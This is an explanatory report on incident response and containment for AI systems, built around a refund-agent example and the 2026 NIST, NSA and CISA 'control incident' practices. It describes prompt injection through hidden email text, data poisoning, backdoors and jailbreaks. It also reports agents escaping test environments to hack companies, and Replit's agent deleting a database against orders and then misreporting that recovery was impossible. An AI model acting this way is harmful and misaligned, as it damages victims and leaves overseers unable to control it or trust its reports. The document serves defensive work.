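# Incident response, vulnerability management and adversarial testing for AI systems

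## Ordinary incident response and the parts of an AI system

Incident response is what an organisation does when someone has broken into its computers or seems about to. The organisation finds out what happened, stops the damage, removes the cause and restores services. Vulnerability management is the ongoing work of finding and repairing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Many companies add adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system under agreed rules, and audits, in which someone independent examines the work against stated criteria.

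Security teams developed these routines for servers, laptops, networks and conventional software, and companies that build or use AI now have to apply them to AI systems. An AI system is a model together with its prompts, data sources, memory, tools, credentials and the software that runs it. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text, and companies increasingly let the output trigger actions in the world.

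### Incident response as NIST describes it

The usual American reference for incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes security guidance for federal agencies and any company that chooses to adopt it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version, which security teams know as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It replaced a handbook from August 2012.

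They define an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a server answering a request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, including power cuts. They take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 US statute, which covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition also includes violations, and imminent threats of violations, of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules. Confidentiality is lost when an unauthorized person reads the data, integrity when someone improperly alters it, and availability when its owner cannot access it. There is disagreement about whether the definition also covers an AI system that causes harm without an attacker.

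The 2012 handbook presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards that informed the next round of preparation. This suited a time when, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues therefore spread the work across the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general catalogue of security outcomes.

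Suppose an attacker tricks an employee of an online retailer into giving up a password and starts copying customer records. Govern covers the policy the retailer settled beforehand, including who may take the customer database offline. Identify covers knowing which systems the retailer owns and what threatens them. Protect covers safeguards such as a second login step, which might have stopped the attacker. Detect covers noticing a large download at three in the morning and working out whether it is an attack. Respond covers locking the account, finding out how the attacker got in and telling the people who need to know. Recover covers the return to normal operation.

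Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not an incident has happened, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from all six functions go into Improvement, a category within Identify, and from there back into every function. Nelson and colleagues want staff to share each lesson as soon as they learn it, rather than wait for the closing review as in the older cycle.

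They also call for a written record of who has authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and for contracts that state what an outside service provider may do on its own, such as switching off a service to contain an attack. They deliberately leave out the details of handling an incident, because these change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed publication. Companies fill the gap with playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for particular kinds of incident.

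### Vulnerability management

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so. Managing vulnerabilities is a cycle of five steps. A company keeps an inventory of the software it runs, including the version of each program. It finds flaws in that software through scanning tools, its own testing, outside researchers and announcements from suppliers. It scores each flaw to decide which to repair first. It repairs the flaw, usually by installing a corrected version, and then verifies that the repair works. By then the inventory has changed, and the cycle starts again.

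This work relies on two public schemes. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that suppliers, customers and scanning tools can all identify it the same way. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a formula based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw across a network. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

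With the Log4Shell flaw, companies went through the whole cycle in a few weeks. In December 2021, researchers disclosed that a widely used logging component for Java programs let outsiders run their own code on a server. The flaw got the number CVE-2021-44228 and the maximum severity score of 10. Many companies then spent weeks finding out which of their products contained the component, because their inventories were inadequate. The first fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own CVE number.

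### The parts of an AI system

Suppose the same retailer sets up a customer-service agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps with limited human direction. This one reads incoming email, looks up the order, checks the refund rules and can issue refunds without an employee's approval. The retailer rents the model from another company, which makes that company the provider and the retailer the deployer.

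In October 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, a guide to what can go wrong with an AI system. It covers only what is specific to AI, on the ground that NIST and others have dealt with the rest. It sorts security incidents by the part of the system they affect, from the data and the model to the underlying infrastructure.

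**Training data** are the texts and examples a provider builds a model from. Data poisoning means tampering with training or reference data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. CoSAI gives the example of fake reviews that make a model favour certain products. If the retailer trains its model further on old support conversations, a fraudster could plant conversations in which a certain kind of complaint always ends in a full refund.

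**Weights** are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that determine what the model does with its input, so a thief who copies them has the model. Weights can also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If the fraudster's planted conversations all share an odd phrase, the agent may treat customers correctly unless they use that phrase.

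A model also learns during training to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer who gets the support agent to write a phishing email has jailbroken it.

**The system prompt** is the text that the retailer places before every conversation, telling the model to be polite, to give refunds only within 30 days and never to refund more than $200. An outsider may extract it, or an insider may change it. It can also contain mistakes, and a typo that turns 30 days into 300 costs the retailer money even though nobody attacked the system.

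**The retrieval source** is the collection of documents from which the software adds passages to the model's input while preparing an answer. Here it holds the refund policy and the product manuals. Anyone who can edit those documents can steer the agent. CoSAI has a playbook for a subtler case, in which the attacker changes only the tags that determine which documents the search returns.

**Memory** is the notes the agent keeps from one conversation to use in later ones. If an email plants a false note that a certain customer has standing approval for refunds, the agent can keep approving them long after the retailer has deleted the email.

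**Tools** are the functions the agent can call, here the order lookup and the refund. Through them, an error in the agent's text can lead to a wrong payment. **Credentials** are the keys and passwords the tools run under, and they limit what the agent can do. A refund tool that runs on the finance department's key can access everything the finance department can. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the security agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK listed privilege first among the risks in their spring 2026 guidance on agents.

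**The harness** is the software around the model. It collects the email, combines it with the system prompt, the policy passages and the notes, sends everything to the model, runs the tool calls the model returns, and records each step. It is conventional code with ordinary software bugs, so the CVE catalogue suits it well. The harness is also a good place for hard limits. If it rejects any refund above $200, nobody can get around the limit by sending an email that persuades the model, whereas a limit set only in the system prompt depends on the model complying with it.

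Prompt injection, which CoSAI and most other guidance put near the top of their lists of attacks, involves these parts together. It is text in a model's input, often hidden in a document or web page, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a customer could email a refund agent about a broken kettle and add, in white text on a white background, that the support department has approved a refund to a new account. The harness passes the whole email to the model, and the agent pays the refund. CoSAI distinguishes injection in the prompt itself from "indirect" injection in material the model consults, but this email fits neither category neatly because it is both the request and the material. The attack doesn't need a jailbreak because the agent is meant to pay refunds.

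### Where the old routine strains

Three properties of AI systems make trouble for routines that grew up around conventional software.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An investigator who resends the kettle email may therefore get a refusal. CoSAI tells operators to keep the raw output of the original exchange because they may not be able to reproduce it.

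Fixes are also harder to verify when an attack works only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance that fifty attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a tester could easily conclude that an unrepaired flaw had been fixed. It takes about 150 attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures down to 5%.

Attackers can use natural language to attack a language model. They exploited a related weakness in older software by typing database commands into web forms, and programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data together as one stretch of text. Developers can train it to give the retailer's instructions priority, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. The fraudulent email contains only sentences, so a virus scanner would find nothing in it.

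Finally, a flaw may lie in the model's weights. A programmer can point to the faulty line in conventional code and to its replacement, but weights cannot be read line by line. Staff can test how a model behaves, and researchers can trace some of its inner workings, but nobody can certify that billions of weights contain no backdoor. The provider can retrain the model or return to an older version, but either step may change behaviour unrelated to the flaw.

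NIST heard much the same from practitioners at its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists among their concerns incidents that investigators cannot reproduce, injections that ordinary network monitoring misses, and agents that keep operating through other connected services after staff isolate one machine. NIST concluded in its report that life cycles made for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and it plans to revise SP 800-61 accordingly. Because the report draws on attendees' expectations, it is better evidence of where they foresee problems than of how often problems occur.

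The "SI" in that report's title, also used in other recent US documents, stands for "super intelligence". The abbreviation comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). President Trump, who had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, told federal agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official writing. For now, SI covers whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the order's full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Agencies need not correct older documents, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

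The choice of term can cause confusion because "super intelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use it for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, while the government's current usage also covers a refund agent.

### CoSAI's mapping onto the NIST functions

CoSAI keeps the NIST life cycle and adds AI-specific tasks to it. The table lists some of these tasks and how each applies to the refund agent.

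| NIST function | Tasks in CoSAI's framework | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may put new weights into use; fix vendors' duties in contracts | Name the employee who may switch off refunds |
| Identify | List datasets, models, prompts, connections and dependencies; assess threats such as poisoning | Record the model version, system prompt, policy pages and keys |
| Protect | Encrypt stored weights, restrict access, filter input and output | Cap refunds in the harness |
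| Detect | Watch prompts, outputs and tool calls for odd patterns | Raise an alarm when refunds per hour jump |
| Respond | Swap in a safe earlier version, slow traffic, revoke leaked keys | Revoke the refund key and let the agent go on answering questions |
| Recover | Restore or retrain from trusted versions, clean memory and sources, test before full return | Delete planted notes and resend the attack email many times |
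| Improvement | Feed the incident into training, monitoring and playbooks | Add the kettle email to the regular tests |

CoSAI offers no measurements of how well companies fare with these checklists, and no single company can do everything on them. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training and the infrastructure it runs on. It leaves prompts, application-level filters, compliance monitoring and incident detection to the companies that use the model. A retailer that traces its bad refunds to the model's weights can revoke the refund key the same afternoon, but it has to wait for the provider to repair the model.

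## What counts as an AI incident

When a refund agent starts paying the wrong people, someone has to decide who should respond. The security team handles attacks, but if nobody attacked, the problem may belong to the engineers who run the agent or to a product manager who has never taken part in an incident. Black Hills Information Security (2026), a firm that tests its clients' defences, listed the lack of a concrete definition as a challenge in AI incident response. US agencies have offered several definitions, and each leaves out cases that another covers.

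### The definitions

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is a partnership between technology companies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps US organisations defend their networks. The JCDC's January 2025 playbook adapts the statute behind NIST's general definition. It defines an AI incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or information stored on either. An attacker who gets customer records out of the refund agent has therefore caused an AI incident even if the model itself is intact.

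CISA had used a stricter definition at a 2024 exercise with industry. According to SecurityWeek, an incident also had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to require intervention. The playbook doesn't require either. This matters for theft, because copying a model's weights doesn't disrupt the system's behavior.

However, the JCDC left out the second half of the statute's definition, which covers violations of law, security policy and acceptable-use rules. A customer who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails has probably broken the provider's acceptable-use rules, so the general definition arguably covers the case while the JCDC's does not.

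At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*. The first, an AI cybersecurity incident, is an attack on an AI system, and they defined it in the JCDC's wording. The second, an AI-induced incident, is one in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm without its security being compromised. This category includes misuse, such as a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon, and malfunctions, such as false statements or replies that encourage a user's delusions. They also suggested that NIST might limit the second category to harms to national security and public safety, which would exclude nearly all cases in which an AI system gives a wrong refund.

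An AI cybersecurity incident requires only imminent danger, while an AI-induced incident requires actual harm. A malfunction that an employee catches in time therefore counts as neither.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented another scheme, from 2021, that separates intentional incidents, such as data poisoning, from unintentional ones, such as user error. The two schemes classify the criminal with the bioweapon differently, because the criminal acts intentionally but leaves the AI system's security intact.

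On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA added another term, "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The agencies don't define "significant". The definition applies whether the agent is in development, under evaluation or in use, and whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed.

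A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the refund agent tries to pay $5,000 and the harness rejects the payment, the retailer loses nothing but learns that only one safeguard prevented the payment.

In a footnote, the agencies compare this with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, an AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. Control incidents can also happen without an intrusion, and the agencies' examples include unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

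### The ten Key Practices

The document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but they say the practices may also apply to deployers. CISA singled out "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

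The table lists a few of the measures under each practice. It is based on the agencies' text and, for the later practices, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access a task needs; assume they will often find and exploit misconfigurations |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Set severity scores, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders |
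| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watch the model, harness, host and network; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; attack the monitors in tests |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep weights, environments and time-stamped logs; have people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke credentials |
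| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised |
| Report | 9. Notice to government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. Public information | Publish details where appropriate |

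All ten are voluntary, but the law firm expects courts and insurers to treat them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. It also expects the definition of a control incident to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The firm's lawyers advise on such matters, and no court has yet tested their forecast.

### What "uninstructed" leaves out

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies count actions caused by an adversarial prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so they don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

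The hidden text in the email about the broken kettle gets the refund agent to pay a fraudster. This is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident, because the fraudster instructed the agent. If the email had no hidden text and the agent broke the refund rules because the customer sounded upset, the retailer would lose the same amount. But nobody would have instructed the agent to break the rules, so this would be a control incident if the sum were significant.

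The distinction matters because the two cases need different investigations. After an injection, responders look for the attacker and the channel that carried the text. When nobody directed the agent, they have to examine its training, its task and the limits placed on it. But the classification depends on the cause, and on the first day responders usually know only what happened. A company that waits to assign the case until it knows whether the agent was following an attacker will lose time it needs to stop the payments.

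Cases in which an operator gives a mistaken instruction are also hard to classify. In some of the evaluation accidents of 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real companies after testers told the models they were in an offline simulation. The testers had ordered an attack, but not on those companies. The agencies' examples of control incidents include the exploitation of a weakness "introduced by human error", which suggests that they would count such a case, but this isn't clear from the definition alone.

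In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security vendor, objects that the NIST document overlooks most of the organisations that get hurt. By his count, four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He also complains that the document's definition excludes injections and backdoors, and that its list of layers to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts at a customer's company.

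His complaint about the definition is weaker than his complaint about the audience. A company that loses files to an injection has suffered a cybersecurity incident under both the statute and the JCDC's wording, so it can use the existing guidance. The agencies also ask developers to accept reports from affected outsiders and to notify them, but the victims get no instructions of their own. If someone else's agent targets a company's server, the company needs to know which logs to keep and which tokens to revoke, and most of the ten practices concern systems it doesn't operate. Mitiga has a commercial interest in that gap, but the gap is visible in the agencies' own statement of audience.

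### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers for the following cases.

| Case | AI cybersecurity incident? | AI-induced incident? | Control incident? | Whom to call first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email makes an assistant leak files | Yes | No | No | Security team |
| Replit's agent deletes a production database | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Engineers responsible for the database, then the provider |
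| Spies use accounts at an AI provider (GTG-1002) | No | Yes | No | Provider's misuse team; each target's security team |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak, with no known victim | Doubtful | Not yet | No | Provider's vulnerability team |
| A model slowly loses accuracy | Not without an attacker | Once it does harm | No | Team that maintains the model |

The leaked files are the easy case because confidentiality has been lost, an outsider caused the loss, and a security team already knows how to investigate a data breach, although it will need help from whoever runs the assistant. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could trigger such a leak through the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, without a click from the recipient.

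The Replit case had no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did so with the ordinary rollback function.

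The agent had broken an explicit limit without being told to, so the case closely fits the definition of a control incident. It was also a malfunction that did harm. It is less clear whether it was a cybersecurity incident. The agent had helped to build the application, so the database arguably belonged to a system "created by the AI system", and its contents had become unavailable. But the JCDC's definition requires that the danger arise "without lawful authority", and the agent used access that it had legitimately received. A company that relied on that definition alone might have had no plan for this case, even though the loss looked the same as after a destructive attack.

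Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state and estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. The group had told the model that its members worked for a security company and were carrying out legitimate tests.

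For Anthropic, this was misuse, because users directed the agent to attack the organisations and nobody had stolen or altered the model. Raunak and Cihon list nearly the same pattern, a state actor with several accounts at one provider, as an AI-induced incident. The general statutory definition might also cover it as a violation of acceptable-use rules. For each target, it was an ordinary intrusion that staff could respond to without knowing that an AI system had carried it out.

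It remains an open question who should write guidance for AI-run attacks. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishes three roles AI can play in an incident: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. A deceiver might write better phishing emails for an attacker, and a force-multiplier might run a whole campaign. Nelson, a co-author of NIST's general guidance, points out that it doesn't assume defenders use AI. He asks what guidance defenders should get when only the attacker uses AI.

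When a jailbreak has been published but is not known to have harmed anyone, it is better to treat it as a vulnerability than as an incident until there is evidence of use, because it works only when a user directs the model to misbehave. One could argue that it is already an incident because it imminently jeopardizes the integrity of the system, and this argument is stronger when the system has more access. A jailbroken chatbot that only writes text may produce an offensive poem. If the model can change customer accounts, the deployer should immediately check whether the access controls depend on the model's refusals, and search its logs for the published jailbreak text.

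Slow loss of accuracy often comes from data drift, meaning that the inputs change while the model stays the same. Suppose the retailer starts selling furniture, and a model that learned from complaints about kettles sorts the new complaints badly. If accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week, it is down 13 points after six months, without any agent breaking a limit or attacker breaking in. The decline becomes an AI-induced incident when it harms customers, but it is too gradual for anyone to say which day that happened, so the company has to choose a threshold in advance.

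An attacker can produce the same slow decline by poisoning reference data a little at a time. Saul (2026), who leads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to document beforehand what drift looks like and where a compromise could hide behind normal behaviour. The team that maintains the model should therefore examine the decline first and call security at an agreed point.

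### Whether AI incidents need their own process

Since the cases go to so many different teams, some practitioners argue that AI incidents need a process of their own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Existing response plans assume a human adversary.
2. In some AI incidents there is no such adversary, because the model itself takes the harmful action.
3. The usual methods of detection, containment, investigation and recovery depend on that assumption, so they fail in these incidents.
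4. Adapting the old plan would cost more, or leave more gaps, than writing a new one.

The first premise of RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) is "Your incident response plan assumes a human adversary." Such a plan is designed for an attacker who steals a password, moves through the network and leaves traces. This is true of many companies' plans, but less so of NIST's current guidance, which also recognises adverse events without an attacker.

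The second premise is true, as the Replit case shows. The third is partly true. In an abstract for the NIST workshop, Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged, and architecturally complex" and said that traditional methods were not designed for it. According to MeriTalk, participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. But much of the traditional approach still works. Lemkin recovered his database with a rollback, which engineers used long before agents existed.

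The argument then depends on the fourth premise, which is where the practitioners at the workshop disagreed with the call for a fresh start. In one of the talk abstracts collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Saul argued that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", only the same planning cycle with new assets, people and kinds of failure. He conceded that each phase needs rethinking. Containment, for example, may mean choosing between stopping an agent halfway through a task and cutting off a document store that other systems need.

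Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, holds that the incident response life cycle still applies to AI but falls short in detection, containment, recovery and investigation. He rejects both treating AI as ordinary IT and starting over. He would contain an agent by restricting its authority, and would record in advance the conditions needed to reproduce an incident. Recovery would have to repair the system and produce evidence for governance.

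*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who also think companies can largely control agents with established security measures. These are all opinions, many from people who sell security services, and none is based on a comparison between companies with separate processes and companies that adapted their old ones.

The case for one process with several branches is stronger. When the refund agent misbehaves, the person on call can't know whether the cause is a fraudster, a typo in the system prompt or the model's own error. A single process lets that person start with the same first steps and bring in specialists once the evidence shows which ones are needed, whereas two separate processes would require guessing the cause before responding. A company will still need new instructions for the branches, and it has to bring in engineers who, as Saul notes, may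 never have taken part in an incident response.

On 2 November 2026, NIST announced Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). According to MeriTalk, NIST is also considering a two-part revision of SP 800-61, its existing incident response guidance. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The leaked files would fall under Part A, while the Replit deletion, Anthropic's side of GTG-1002 and a harmful loss of accuracy would fall under Part B.

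Part B departs further from SP 800-61, which has been a guide for security teams, because these cases may need other staff. It is also the less certain of the two parts, and NIST has set no deadlines for either. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents. Until NIST supplies them, a company has to write its own definitions into its plan and its contracts with providers.

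### Triage

Triage means deciding which incidents to deal with first and how many people to call in for them. NIST's 2012 handbook ranked incidents by their effect on services, their effect on information and the effort needed to recover. The Key Practices tell organisations to set severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, but they name only broad factors, such as what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside or outside the company. The agencies listed severity scores as an area for future work.

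A company that makes its own severity scale can start by asking how much harm the incident has done, how many people and systems it has reached, whether anyone can undo it, and what the agent could still do with its permissions. Adding up a separate score for each answer would give odd results, because the answers depend on one another. For example, an agent that deletes a worthless temporary file has done something irreversible, but that shouldn't make the incident severe.

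The first three answers together give a better estimate of the damage so far. Total harm grows with the number of people affected, so a $5 error on each of 40,000 bills costs customers $200,000. Less harm remains if the error can be reversed. The retailer can correct the bills, but it can't recall customer records that someone has already copied. Harm that is hard to price, such as an injury or the exposure of medical files, needs a high minimum score however many people it affects.

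Permissions determine how much worse an incident can get. Suppose the refund agent has made three wrong payments of $150 each. The damage so far is $450, which would hardly justify calling someone at night. But if the harness allows refunds of up to $200 and the agent can issue 30 an hour, it could pay out another $6,000 every hour, or $48,000 in the eight hours before the office opens. If there is no cap and the refund tool uses the finance department's key, the possible loss is far larger. The team should rate the incident by the damage so far or by what could follow before someone steps in, whichever is worse.

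The severity of a near-miss depends entirely on the harm it could have caused. A gradual loss of accuracy may have a wide reach, but the damage grows slowly, so the response can often wait until the next working day. A prompt injection that leaks files to an outsider deserves a high rating even after a single message, because the agent may be able to read thousands more files and the leak cannot be undone.

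The first rating is provisional. In the Replit case, the agent told Lemkin that the data was gone, so he had reason to rate the loss as permanent until he tried the rollback. Responders should therefore test whether they can undo the damage instead of relying on the agent's account. It is often easier to limit further damage than to repair the damage already done. Once the retailer revokes the refund key, for example, the agent can't make another payment, whatever caused the first three.

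## Containing an AI system during an incident

Containment means temporary measures that stop further harm while the cause is still unknown; the lasting repair comes later and may take weeks. In a blog post on AI incidents, Microsoft advises responders to contain the harm first and investigate in parallel. Its own teams try to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking inputs, applying filters and restricting access. Over the next 24 hours they look for related cases and extend those measures, and after that they fix the source.

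### Why isolating a machine may not be enough

When malware infects an employee's laptop, the security team usually disconnects the laptop from the network. This works because the malware runs on that laptop and reaches everything else through it. The refund agent, by contrast, is spread over several companies. Its model runs at the provider, its harness runs on a rented server, and its tools act through the mail service and the payment company. If the team disconnects the server, the cloud platform may start a replacement that picks up the queue of unread email. Someone who has stolen the refund key can also still use it from any other computer.

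Many of these connections use OAuth, a standard that gives one program limited access to an account at another service without the account's password. The service issues an access token, which works for whoever presents it, and often a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens when the old ones expire. Revoking only the access token may therefore block access for no more than an hour. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so even a revoked access token can work until it expires.

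In his abstract for NIST, Lambros proposed restricting an agent's authorization scope, which is everything its credentials and tools allow it to do, instead of isolating network segments. Japan's AI Safety Institute says in *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that responders, who are used to isolating a device, a server or an account, can easily isolate too much or too little of an AI system because its behaviour comes from models, data and outside services together.

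Responders can narrow an agent's authority in several ways. Revoking a token at the service that issued it works even if an attacker controls the harness. Removing a tool from the harness is quick, but the token stays valid for anyone who has copied it. If write access is cut, the refund agent can look up orders without changing anything, but the agent could still put one customer's address in an email to another. Blocking outbound traffic to all but a few listed destinations keeps the agent from sending files to an attacker's server, but it doesn't stop a leak through the mail service the agent needs.

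### The Salesloft Drift compromise

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens in an attack that affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. Most of them had no infected machine to isolate. The attack went through Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and that many had connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Cyber Daily reported that the attackers got into the cloud environment of Drift's owner, Salesloft, and took OAuth tokens for its customers' integrations.

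Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own case. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. It then disabled the Drift account, removed all Salesloft software and disconnected every third-party integration from Salesforce, before reconnecting the services one by one with new secrets.

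Cloudflare saw no attacker activity after 17 August, so the revocation may have prevented further access but came too late to prevent the data theft. The public notice of 20 August didn't help customers respond. It asked them to re-authenticate the connection but didn't mention the token theft (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

The first round of containment was also too narrow. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), initially described a problem with the Salesforce connection. An update on 28 August added that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked, and switched off the integration.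 It told Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Salesloft eventually took Drift offline.

The stolen data contained more credentials, which Larsen and colleagues believe were the attackers' main aim. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers had pasted into them. It replaced all the tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

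The attackers didn't need to manipulate the chatbot's model, because the tokens let them query Salesforce directly. The case is therefore good evidence about the credentials that AI products accumulate, but provides little evidence about how to stop a misbehaving model.

### Measures from narrow to broad

Responders have more choices when the agent itself causes the harm. The table lists the measures from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough estimates for a company that has already built and tested the switches.

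| Measure | Speed | What it stops | What it breaks | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Minutes | Attacks with known wording | Some honest requests | The attack text, if the filter deletes it |
| Rate limit | Minutes | Rapid growth of losses | Service at busy times | Little |
| Disabled tool | Seconds to minutes | Actions through that tool | One function, for every customer | The state of a task in progress |
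| Read-only mode | Minutes | Payments and changes to records, but not leaks | All tasks that change something | Logs, if the agent's own access writes them |
| Human approval | Minutes to start, then a delay for each action | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Speed, and the reviewers' other work | Little |
| Frozen memory or retrieval source | Minutes | New planted notes or documents | Access to recent information | Planted notes, if staff reset the memory instead of freezing it |
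| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to a day | Faults that arrived with the new version | Features that depend on the new version | The faulty version, if nobody keeps a copy |
| Full shutdown | Seconds to minutes | All further actions by the agent, but not use of stolen keys | The whole service and whatever depends on it | Temporary files and unfinished work |

Filters are quick but easy to get around. The fraudster with the broken kettle only has to reword the hidden sentence. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs necessary in the first hours but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution".

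A rate limit reduces the loss even if nobody knows how the attack works. If each refund is $200, lowering the limit from 30 refunds an hour to three cuts the retailer's maximum loss from $6,000 an hour to $600. A rate limit doesn't help against a leak, where a single email may do all the damage.

Human approval takes a lot of staff time at the agent's normal pace. If an employee needs four minutes to check a refund, 30 refunds an hour will occupy two people without a break. Reviewers also need to see the original email and the order, because the agent's summary may repeat the fraudster's story.

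The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. This makes the output more consistent, which helps if the failure is a rare accident. But if the model's most likely response to the kettle email is to pay, a lower temperature will make it pay more often.

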